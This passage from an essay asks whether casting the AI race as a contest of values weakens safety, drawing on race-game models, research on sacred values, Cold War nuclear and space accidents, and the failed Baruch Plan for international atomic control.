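To play safe, the competitor needs to be 50% confident that the rival will be safe if L is 2, and 80% confident if L is −4. A values frame could lower L, since being overtaken by a tyranny sounds worse than being overtaken by a commercial competitor. It could also lower p, the competitor's confidence, because people who think a regime lies to its own citizens are unlikely to believe its promises about testing. A competitor that is 60% confident plays safe when L is 2, but rushes if L falls to −4, or if L stays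 at 2 and its confidence falls to 40%.

The jump from 50% to 80% is probably too large, though. A competitor that hates losing more should also dislike it more when both sides rush, because the rival might win. If it has an even chance of losing, its payoff when both rush should fall by half as much as L, from 4 to 1. It would then need about 71% confidence.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

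More trust would solve the game above, but not a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a model that can be either game. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A, the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that develops normally while the other accelerates has a chance x, below 0.5, of finishing first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is smaller, the countries can settle on normal development, provided each expects the other to do the same.

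A larger difference between A and B has much the same effect as enmity. Suppose that x is 0.3, c is 1 and A is 10. If coming second is worth 6, then (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 0.8, which is less than c, and restraint can last. If both countries become convinced that coming second is worth only 2, the product rises to 1.6, which is more than c, and each country accelerates even if it fully trusts the other. On this account, the values frame could remove the reason to cooperate as well as make cooperation harder to arrange.

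By contrast, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that how bad losing would be doesn't affect whether a country gains by breaking a joint pause. In the post's model, nobody gets superintelligence if both sides pause, so a country considering breaking the pause weighs only the benefit of winning against the chance of destroying everyone. If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk of more than 10% makes a joint pause stable. Fear of losing still makes each side want more assurance that the other has paused.

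The two models give different results because Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the countries will certainly build AGI. Under that assumption, restraint only delays the win, so a competitor still has to worry about who the winner will be. The rival's political system matters less if restraint means that nobody wins. Trust is therefore more useful to a government that wants to stop than to one that only wants everybody to test more carefully.

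Fear of an accident can also offset enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe can be much worse than a defeat. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins, and hostility is part of a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0 to 1. The following figures are for two equally capable countries in a race where small differences in speed matter a lot. At a winner's advantage of 1, the paper's formulas imply that neither country would break a joint pause if it thought a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At 0.7, that threshold falls to 0.8 times. The threshold for pausing while the other country races is much higher, at 8.9 times for a winner's advantage of 1 and 5.9 times for 0.7.

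Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe won't slow a race that is already under way. A country that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so the harm from a shared catastrophe counts equally against racing and waiting, and making the catastrophe worse doesn't change the decision. Abraham and colleagues get a more hopeful result partly because the countries in their model choose before the race has begun. Tan's conclusion also depends on second place being worth almost nothing, which may be true of a war for survival but is a strong assumption about any other kind of competition. The more dramatic versions of the values frame rest on the same assumption. One of Tan's remedies is to share enough of the winner's prize to make coming second tolerable.

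### When a value becomes sacred

All of these models start with a number for how bad it is to lose, and none of them shows that a speech or a policy paper can change it. The reason behind the number doesn't affect the results either. If a general who fears Chinese missiles and a senator who fears Chinese censorship both have an enmity of 0.9, the models predict the same behavior from each. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries share one assessment of the benefits and risks, which excludes the case where rhetoric hardens opinion on only one side.

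Values might work differently from money or military power because a community may treat them as too important to trade for anything else. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls these "sacred values." In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child's life and saving the hospital $1 million. People condemned an administrator who chose the money, but they also thought less of one who saved the child after deliberating for a long time. They could react the same way to an official just for calculating how much accident risk is worth taking to protect freedom.

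Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki tested what happens when someone offers people a bargain over a sacred value. For *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), they surveyed about 600 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. They first identified the people who said they could never give up a particular thing, whatever the benefit. For settlers this was land, and for Palestinians it included the right of refugees to return. Then they randomly gave each person one of three imaginary peace deals:

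- a deal in which the person's own side gave up part of what it held sacred in return for peace
- the same deal with an extra benefit, such as money
- the same deal with a sacrifice by the other side, which would also give up something it held sacred.

The researchers measured people's anger and disgust at the deal and their support for violent opposition to it. The extra benefit made people with sacred values angrier and more supportive of violence, whereas it would have made the deal more acceptable to ordinary bargainers. It did not have this effect on people who cared about the same issues but didn't treat them as sacred. The other side's sacrifice made people with sacred values less angry and less supportive of violence, even though it brought them no material gain.

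If a competitor came to see AI leadership this way, some of the remedies in the models could backfire. Offering it a share of the profits from a rival's AI, as Tan suggests, might look like a bribe to abandon freedom. A painful political concession from Beijing might do more good, though it is hard to think of one the Chinese government would make for AI safety.

In *No Compromise* (2017), the political scientist Timothy Ryan found that in ordinary American politics, people who saw an issue as a matter of right and wrong were more opposed to compromise on it, more inclined to punish politicians who compromised, and more willing to give up material gains. This lends some support to the worry that voters would resist deals with a regime their leaders had called a threat to freedom.

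Neither study tested whether rhetoric makes an issue sacred or moral. Ginges and his colleagues randomly assigned the deals, but the participants already held their beliefs, often after decades of conflict over their homes. Few people have comparable feelings about which country trains the best AI model. AI lab executives also have investors, lawyers and boards who may not share their convictions.

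Moral language could even make people more careful, because human survival is a sacred value for many of them too. When Tetlock and his colleagues told people a version of the hospital story in which the administrator could save only one of two children, people thought more highly of an administrator who took a long time to decide. The effect of moral language might therefore depend largely on whether a government describes a delay for testing as a concession to China or as a way of protecting lives.

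## Did the nuclear and space races cut safety because they were ideological?

The race models take a competitor's hatred of losing as given. The Cold War is an obvious case for studying how that hatred affects real decisions, because American and Soviet leaders described their rivalry as a struggle between political systems for more than forty years. Both countries built nuclear weapons and spacecraft in a hurry, and people died in the accidents that followed.

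An accident during an ideological rivalry may have had other causes. To blame ideology, we would need to find a decision that someone would have made differently if the rival had similar politics. For each of eight cases, the table lists the safety step people skipped and the deadline they were working to.

| Case | What people skipped | Deadline, and who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944–45 | Reconsidering the project once Germany had no bomb; evacuating people near the first test | July 1945, in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin; the army chose the date |
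| Hydrogen bomb decision, 1949–50 | A pledge not to develop the weapon | No fixed date; the first Soviet atomic test made Truman's advisers feel they had little time |
| Mayak waste explosion, September 1957 | Keeping a tank of radioactive waste cool | None known for the tank; Stalin had rushed the plant itself |
| Windscale fire, October 1957 | Proper instruments and written instructions for a risky procedure | Hydrogen bomb tests before a test ban; the British cabinet |
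| Voskhod 1, October 1964 | Pressure suits and a way to escape at launch | Before America's first two-man flight; Soviet leaders and their chief designer |
| Apollo 1, January 1967 | Treating a test in pure oxygen as hazardous | A Moon landing by the end of 1969; President Kennedy |
| Soyuz 1, April 1967 | A successful flight without a crew | Spring 1967; Soviet political leaders |
| Challenger, January 1986 | Waiting for warmer weather, as engineers had advised | The Space Shuttle's flight schedule; NASA |

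### The atomic bomb after Germany gave up

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb, with British help. Many of its scientists had fled fascism and joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own project. If fear of Nazism was driving the work, we would expect it to have slowed down then.

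Joseph Rotblat did leave Los Alamos, sailing for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He explains in *Rotblat Account* that he had joined to prevent a Nazi victory, so when the German project ended, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

Rotblat asked why others who had been just as worried about Germany stayed, and none of the reasons he reported depends on the enemy's politics. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

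Communism may simply have taken the place of Nazism. Over dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. The remark suggests that Groves already had another opponent in mind. But he could have worried about Soviet power without caring about Soviet beliefs, and anti-communism doesn't appear among the reasons Rotblat heard from his colleagues.

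The project's most dangerous shortcut involved its first test, on July 16, 1945. Truman had delayed the Potsdam conference with Stalin and Churchill, hoping to have a working bomb by then, and the army chose a test date to suit the conference even though the project's meteorologist expected bad weather. Project doctors had warned about fallout. The army sent people to measure it but evacuated none of the nearby families, partly because an evacuation would have revealed the test. Five days after the test, the chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, told Groves that the dust had been a potentially serious hazard across a strip almost 90 miles long.

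Carelessness also continued after the war. In May 1946, the physicist Louis Slotin was showing colleagues how to bring a plutonium core close to a chain reaction, using only a screwdriver to keep two halves of a metal shell apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Slotin was under no deadline and in no race. He had done the demonstration many times and had come to trust it.

### The hydrogen bomb

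The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to a memorandum in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the news led the US Atomic Energy Commission to review its entire program, including whether to build a hydrogen bomb. This weapon, then called the "super", would get much of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb.

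The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, and all eight who attended the meeting opposed an all-out effort. They thought a determined program had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They also thought that once someone solved the problem of igniting the fuel, adding more fuel would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted. Six members wrote that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all nations to join the United States in pledging not to build one. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

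These advisers took the Soviet threat seriously. In the same report, they asked for studies on producing more fuel for atomic bombs and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They opposed the hydrogen bomb because they thought the United States didn't need it. They argued that American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb, and that an American program would not discourage a Soviet one. So people could take the same rival seriously and still recommend restraint. Fermi and Rabi even appealed to American values in arguing against the weapon, which they said would put the country "in a bad moral position".

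Truman rejected the advice on January 31, 1950. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, had urged him to go ahead in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). The main reason Strauss gave was that the United States should be as well armed as any possible enemy. He also made an ideological argument, saying he doubted that a government of atheists would give up the weapon on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be intolerable if the Soviet Union had the bomb and the United States didn't. When Truman met his advisers to decide, he reportedly asked whether the Russians could build it. They said yes, and the meeting lasted only a few minutes.

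Ideology probably had more influence on how large the threat looked. Physicist Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* lists the events that had alarmed Americans, including the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 and the founding of the People's Republic of China in 1949. People in the West generally thought that these events had created a single solid bloc. They overestimated the threat, because China and the Soviet Union were openly quarrelling little more than a decade later. A values frame can raise enmity and distort a decision about safety in this way. It's much harder to say that Truman would have chosen differently without that frame, because the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb and a large army whatever Americans thought about communism.

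York came to believe that the advisers had been basically correct. The episode is also a poor test of whether hurry causes accidents, because the advice Truman overruled was not to build the weapon at all. A serious accident came later, in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific exploded with more than twice the expected force, mainly because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Fallout reached 236 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

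### Mayak

Mayak was the Soviet Union's first plutonium factory, in the southern Urals. After Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of building a bomb as fast as possible. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin hurried mainly because the American bomb had upset the balance of power. The factory produced plutonium for the first Soviet bomb in 1949, and in its early years it poured radioactive waste into the local river.

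The explosion happened on September 29, 1957, eight years after Stalin got his bomb and four years after he died. Highly radioactive waste produces its own heat, so the factory kept it in water-cooled tanks. The cooling failed in one tank, the instruments didn't give operators adequate warning, and the waste dried out and exploded. *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017) reports that 10,000 people had to leave their homes.

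Secrecy explains why nobody repaired the cooling in time better than haste does. The original rush had left the factory with crude equipment and a habit of putting production first, but by 1957 its managers had had years to improve both, and no known deadline kept them from making the repair. Residents couldn't complain about a factory that officially didn't exist, and no independent inspector could close it. The Soviet Union didn't officially acknowledge the accident until 1989. American intelligence had reports of it long before then but didn't publish them.

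### Windscale

Less than two weeks after the Mayak explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in northwest England. Britain was a democracy with a free press, and the pressure on its nuclear program came largely from its relationship with the United States, its closest ally. If similar failures occurred there, hatred of an enemy's political system is unlikely to be the main reason.

*The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) explains that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended nuclear collaboration with Britain, which then started its own program. The British built two reactors, or "piles", to make plutonium. Each was a huge block of graphite with horizontal channels for uranium fuel, and air carried the heat away up a chimney about 400 feet high.

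Some of the choices that made the piles dangerous were meant to make them safer. Designers chose air cooling because they worried that if a water-cooled reactor lost its water, they would need to evacuate a larger area than Britain could spare, and because water cooling would have taken longer. But with air cooling, a fire in the pile would get plenty of oxygen and its smoke would go straight up the chimney.

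A young physicist, Terence Price, worked out what such a fire could release and asked for filters. Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, replied, "Don't be so silly lad," according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Sir John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research laboratory, later insisted on filters. By then construction of the chimneys was well under way, so builders had to put the filters at the top, and engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies". In 1950 the program also had to correct a design problem with the fuel. To save time, workers clipped about a million fuel fins by hand, according to an account by Lorna Arnold, the program's official historian, quoted in Lowry (2017).

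The hurry got worse after 1954, when Churchill's government decided to build a hydrogen bomb. According to the London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, the program's aims were "political rather than military right from the start". Churchill thought Britain needed the most modern weapons to keep its influence as a world power, and the military chiefs wanted a say in how the Americans used theirs. The government also wanted to win back the nuclear partnership it had lost in 1946. The program had to test a bomb soon because Washington and Moscow had begun to discuss a ban on nuclear tests, which would have stopped Britain from demonstrating one.

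Windscale therefore had to make tritium, a form of hydrogen for the weapons program, as well as plutonium. To make the tritium, operators loaded the piles with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily. Staff warned about the danger, but production went ahead. In *Windscale 1957, Lorna Arnold*, a review of Arnold's history of the accident, RogerBW (2015) attributes the trouble mainly to an outside demand for tritium as fast as possible and the designers' ignorance of Wigner energy.

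Wigner energy builds up in graphite when neutrons knock its atoms out of place. If enough accumulates, it can escape as a sudden burst of heat, so operators had to heat each pile from time to time to release the energy slowly. The designers hadn't planned for these releases, and the piles' thermometers were in the wrong places to monitor them. The operators' only written guidance was a memo of less than a hundred words.

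The accident happened during one of these releases:

1. On October 7, 1957, operators heated Pile No. 1 to start the release. Most of the pile then seemed to be cooling down.
2. On October 8, they heated it again. Parts of the graphite were still getting hotter, but the instruments didn't make this clear.
3. On October 10, the temperature kept rising, so operators increased the flow of air to cool the pile. The air fed a fire that had probably been burning for two days.
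4. On October 11, after carbon dioxide had failed, they poured in water and shut off the air. The fire went out.

The filters caught much of the radioactive dust but failed to stop two large releases. The authorities banned the sale of milk across 500 square kilometers because it contained radioactive iodine.

The rush for tritium may not have started the fire. Sir William Penney, who led the inquiry, blamed the second heating, which he said came too soon and too fast. He thought it had most likely burst a can of ordinary uranium fuel, but he couldn't entirely rule out a lithium-magnesium cartridge as the source, which would tie the fire directly to the hydrogen bomb. Arnold later concluded that the exact cause was still unclear, but that an accident "had become inevitable" by then. On her account, more careful operation that week would only have delayed one.

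Ideology explains very little of Britain's hurry. If the United States had kept sharing its nuclear research after 1946, Britain would have had much less reason to rush, even though the Soviet Union would have been just as communist. If the Soviet Union had become a democracy in 1955, Churchill's successors would probably still have wanted influence in Washington and a place among the great powers. Ideology was an indirect cause, because fear of Soviet communism was part of why Britain wanted a strong alliance, but the deadline came from the alliance and the possible test ban.

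The alliance also affected what the public learned. Penney delivered his report on October 26, 1957, two days after President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had authorized a meeting between their weapons scientists. Davies quotes the radiation expert Richard Wakeford, who says Macmillan kept the report secret because the failings it described could endanger the talks. Lowry adds that British officials let the Americans think the Windscale staff were to blame. The United States changed its law the following July. The British public couldn't read the full report until 1988, only a year before the Soviet Union admitted the Mayak accident. But Macmillan's government published a short, softened account within weeks, and farmers knew at once that they couldn't sell their milk. No Soviet newspaper reported anything comparable about Mayak.

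Both programs also lacked a strong outside regulator. The UK Atomic Energy Authority ran the Windscale piles and was responsible for their safety. Britain created an independent nuclear inspectorate only after the fire there.

### The race to the Moon

Prestige was a much larger part of what was at stake in the space race. In April 1961 the Soviet Union sent the first person into orbit, and on May 25 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon "before this decade is out". He described a worldwide battle "between freedom and tyranny" and argued that success in space influenced people who were deciding which side to follow. The speech clearly framed the race as a contest of values, and it also set the deadline. In private, Kennedy had asked his vice president for any space program "in which we could win", and he later told NASA's administrator that he wasn't that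 interested in space.

Kennedy's speech committed the country to landing a man on the moon and, in the same sentence, to "returning him safely to the earth". Safety was part of the goal, because a mission that killed its crew would not have impressed anyone.

The Soviet Union's Voskhod 1 flight is the best evidence that a contest for prestige can cut safety. By 1964 the United States was preparing Gemini, a two-person spacecraft. Soviet designers responded by fitting three seats into a capsule built for one. There was no room for pressure suits, so the crew flew without them and would probably have died if the cabin had leaked. They also had no ejection seats and no way to escape if the rocket failed early in the launch. The capsule's only uncrewed test flight had taken place six days earlier. Accounts differ on how much the push for the flight came from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,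 and how much from the chief designer, Sergei Korolev.

The three men flew for a day in October 1964 and landed safely. Soviet publicity presented their light clothing as evidence that the capsule was comfortable and safe. The armed forces had no need for three men in that capsule, so military urgency doesn't explain the flight. Secrecy made the risk easier to take, because foreigners couldn't see what the designers had removed. Crews continued to fly without pressure suits on the later Soyuz spacecraft until June 1971, when a valve opened as Soyuz 11 prepared to return to Earth and all three crew members died. By then the United States had won the race to the Moon, and the crew had been working on a space station.

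Prestige and ideology aren't quite the same, though. Britain wanted a hydrogen bomb for prestige, mainly in the eyes of an ally. If two democracies had raced to land on the Moon first, one of them could have been tempted to take the same shortcut the Soviets took with Voskhod. Kennedy's talk of freedom and tyranny helped make spaceflight a prize worth billions of dollars, but engineers would have been under pressure once governments valued it, for whatever reason.

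#### Apollo 1

On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad when a fire broke out and killed all three. The sealed cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and in those conditions even materials that are hard to light burn violently.

NASA appointed an investigating board, which traced the fire most probably to an electrical arc near the floor of the cabin. The Apollo 204 Review Board, in *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, described a long series of failures:

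- The cabin contained many kinds of combustible material close to possible sources of a spark.
- Pressure inside the cabin held the inner hatch shut, so the crew couldn't open it.
- Nobody responsible for the test had identified it as hazardous, and there were no fire or medical teams standing by.
- When the contractor delivered the spacecraft, it had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders.
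- Staff received 209 pages of changes to the test procedure on the evening before the test.

The last two items suggest a program in a hurry, although the board didn't think the late changes had contributed to the accident. Discover's *Why Apollo Had a Flammable Pure Oxygen Environment* gives stronger evidence of schedule pressure. NASA had already told the contractor, North American, to look for and remove fire hazards. The resulting changes went only into the later version of the spacecraft, which would go to the Moon, because NASA thought it was too late to change Grissom's.

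But a shortage of time doesn't explain why NASA regarded the test as safe. Experts had warned about the danger for years. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* describes a 1964 study for NASA in which Emmanuel Roth warned that most fabrics, even some that were supposed to be flameproof, would burn violently in the Apollo cabin. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* points out that NASA's launch center didn't apply its existing safety procedures for hazardous tests because NASA hadn't classified the rehearsal as hazardous. Those procedures would have taken little time compared with redesigning the spacecraft.

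The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, in its *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968), found no adequate explanation for the oversight. NASA officials told the senators they thought they had eliminated everything that could start a fire. The committee blamed "overconfidence and complacency" after many successful tests in pure oxygen. None of the review board's findings mentions the Soviet Union, though a mainly technical investigation might not have looked for political causes.

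#### Soyuz 1

By April 1967, the Soviet Union hadn't flown a cosmonaut for two years, while the United States had completed ten Gemini missions in that time. The new Soyuz spacecraft was supposed to end the gap that month with two launches, a docking in orbit and a spacewalk from one craft to the other. With the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution coming that autumn, the country's leaders wanted a spectacular success.

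Soyuz wasn't ready. Its earlier launches without a crew had all gone wrong, and on the most recent flight a hole had burned through the heat shield. These failures are damning enough on their own, and they are much better documented than the popular story that engineers listed 203 faults before the launch and officials ignored them. That number comes from recollections published long afterwards, and historians dispute it, along with the more dramatic stories about warnings that never reached the leadership.

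Vladimir Komarov, who had also commanded Voskhod 1, took off on April 23. One of the two solar panels failed to open, the spacecraft was hard to control, and mission control cancelled the second launch. On the way down, the main parachute stayed in its container and the reserve tangled. Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground.

A political deadline contributed to this accident more clearly than to Apollo 1, because managers put a man on a spacecraft that had not passed its tests. They did so partly because of competition with America and partly because of the anniversary. But the parachute problem had not appeared in the earlier flights, so even a much more patient program might have missed it.

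### After the accidents

Both sides paused crewed flights after fatal accidents, which suggests that ideology did not make delay intolerable to either. NASA didn't launch another crew until October 1968, more than twenty months after the Apollo 1 fire. The Soviet Union waited eighteen months after Komarov's death and launched its next cosmonaut also in October 1968.

Both countries used the pause in crewed flights to make repairs. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* reports that 1,500 people directly supported the American investigation. NASA replaced flammable materials, filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad, and installed a hatch that opened outwards within seconds. Soviet engineers fixed the parachute system and docked pairs of Soyuz spacecraft without anyone on board. Leaders in both countries still talked about freedom and socialism much as they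 had before.

Apollo landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline. NASA therefore had enough time to make the flammable cabin safer and still win the race, so the deadline hadn't forced managers to choose between the two, although they couldn't have known that in January 1967.

The competition still encouraged some risks. In December 1968, NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, which had lost two engines on its previous flight. NASA had changed the mission's plan mainly because the lunar lander was late, but officials also knew that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon. The Soviet Union had more reason to gamble because it was about to lose. But after its uncrewed Zond 6 spacecraft flew around the Moon in November 1968, lost cabin pressure and crashed on landing, Soviet managers decided not to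 put cosmonauts on the next flight, and Apollo 8's crew became the first people to fly around the Moon.

One reason for this caution may be that public failures damage prestige. A contest to impress the world therefore gives governments a reason to avoid failures that the world can see, but not much reason to avoid others. NASA's accidents were on the front page the next day, and the Soviet Union couldn't hide the death of a famous cosmonaut whose flight it had already announced, but it could hide the explosion of a nuclear waste tank.

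### Challenger

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and the shuttle took off at about 36°F (2°C).

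The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger accident, described pressure from a flight schedule that NASA couldn't keep up with. The agency had flown nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. It had promised Congress that the shuttle would be cheap and fly often, and it had commercial customers waiting. The commission found no outside pressure to launch that day. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), also emphasizes that people gradually came to accept damage to the seals because earlier shuttles had returned with it. The senators had said something similar about NASA's use of pure oxygen nearly twenty years earlier.

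Columbia is a better example than Challenger of an accident without an ideological rival, because the Cold War wasn't over when Challenger was lost in 1986. Foam damaged Columbia's wing at launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way home in February 2003. Investigators again found that schedule pressure had influenced NASA's managers, who had promised to finish a stage of the International Space Station by a certain date. Russia, the old Cold War rival, was a partner in the station.

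### What the deadlines had in common

Deadline pressure helps explain what happened at Windscale and on Voskhod 1, Soyuz 1 and Challenger. It explains part of what happened on Apollo 1 and little of what happened at Mayak. The Windscale deadline came from a British cabinet that wanted to impress the United States, the Soviet ones from politicians, and the Challenger one from NASA, which had customers to serve. This suggests that a deadline can damage safety whatever the reason for it, especially if the people in charge have stopped believing in the danger.

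We can't tell from these cases how much deadlines raise the risk. They are famous because something went wrong or nearly did, and a fair test would also count projects that met tight deadlines without hurting anyone. The ten crewed Gemini flights had the same rival, the same presidential deadline and the same pure oxygen as Apollo 1, and all of their astronauts returned safely.

The other possible causes are difficult to separate. Military urgency was strong in the Manhattan Project, the hydrogen bomb decision and the early years of Mayak, but it can't explain the space accidents. Secrecy protected bad practices at Mayak and Windscale and on Voskhod 1. But NASA worked in public, and it had access to plenty of published research on oxygen fires before Apollo 1. Regulation was weak in every case, because the organization with a target to meet also judged whether its own work was safe. Weak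 regulation is therefore a plausible cause in all of them, but without a strongly regulated program for comparison, we can't tell from these cases how much difference it made.

Serious safety failures happened without ideological motives, and both space programs became more careful while ideology was as strong as ever. So ideology was neither necessary for cutting safety nor enough to prevent a long pause. It could still have made matters worse. It probably made the communist bloc look more united than it was in 1949, and it helped Kennedy persuade Congress to pay for a race with a deadline. In both cases it influenced the decision to compete, years before engineers decided to skip any tests. If leaders had described the same races in purely military terms, they might have set later deadlines or none, but there is no way to test this.

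The comparison with AI is weakest on deadlines. NASA could count the months left before 1970 and decide how many to spend on repairs, which is the most reassuring part of the space race's record. Max Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that reaching orbit and landing on the Moon were clear milestones, while AI development is continuous and has no definite end. An AI company that delays a model for testing has no fixed date to plan around, and its nearest deadline may be whenever a competitor releases something better.

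## Did ideological hostility stop the superpowers from cooperating on safety?

NASA could make its own spacecraft safer without Moscow's consent, but cooperating on safety is harder because the rival has to agree. If ideological hostility prevents such cooperation, we would expect very little of it between the superpowers during the Cold War. Their first and most ambitious attempt failed.

### The Baruch Plan

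In December 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed that the new United Nations should have a commission on atomic energy. A group of consultants that included Oppenheimer drew up an American proposal, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two officials in charge. The consultants didn't think inspections alone would stop a country from secretly making bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce material for a weapon. The plants would be spread across several countries, so no one country would gain much if the arrangement collapsed. The consultants left out punishments for cheating because, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they didn't want to suggest they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

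President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). He added punishments that no country could veto. On June 14, 1946, he told the commission it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different proposal.

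| | Baruch's proposal | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet atomic resources | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end of the process | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Cheating | International punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
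| Security Council veto | Doesn't apply to atomic matters | Applies as usual |

Neither side changed its position in the next six months. On December 30 the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes Gromyko objecting that the plan violated the UN Charter. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote changed nothing. The IAEA, the UN's present-day nuclear agency, says that in 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the commission reported that further talks would serve no useful purpose.

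The best evidence that ideology sank the plan is a private conversation from October 1946. A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. This was a great power's objection to foreign supervision, and Sobolev didn't mention communism or capitalism. Lindsay treated it as a point about political systems, concluding that no understanding based on trust was possible "between the two systems of government".

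Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. Several of them would have been just as serious between two rivals with the same politics:

- Any sequence of steps favored somebody. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards to play, their uranium and the state of their research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.
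- Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to find Soviet plants.
- The United States was sending its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Europe.
- Stalin was already rushing to build his own bomb. Gromyko, quoted in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

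Many American officials also saw little need for a deal because they thought a Soviet bomb was many years away. A popular joke in Washington was that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase.

Ideology did make some of these problems worse. Inspectors threatened Stalin's military secrets and also his control over his own people. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Romania and Iran, partly because each wanted neighbors and allies with a political system like its own. Zaidi and Dafoe think these incompatible systems made relations more zero-sum than relations between great powers are today. So the nature of the Soviet regime mattered, but this doesn't show that American descriptions of it did. Stalin would have had the same reasons to keep inspectors out even if American officials had spoken politely about communism.

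Tact may have helped a little. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, says that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version at once, though Baruch had changed the terms as well as the tone. In another case, softer language led nowhere. In November 1946 Stalin approved a new point in the Soviet proposal, calling for permanent international control and special inspection bodies. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had asked for it because the Americans were criticizing the proposal for leaving out control. Stalin's bomb program continued, and the Wilson Center article warns against assuming that either man thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

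The failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence that a contest of values prevents cooperation on safety, because the plan asked the United States to give up its most powerful weapon and the Soviet Union to give up the chance of building one.

### Why the bomb stayed

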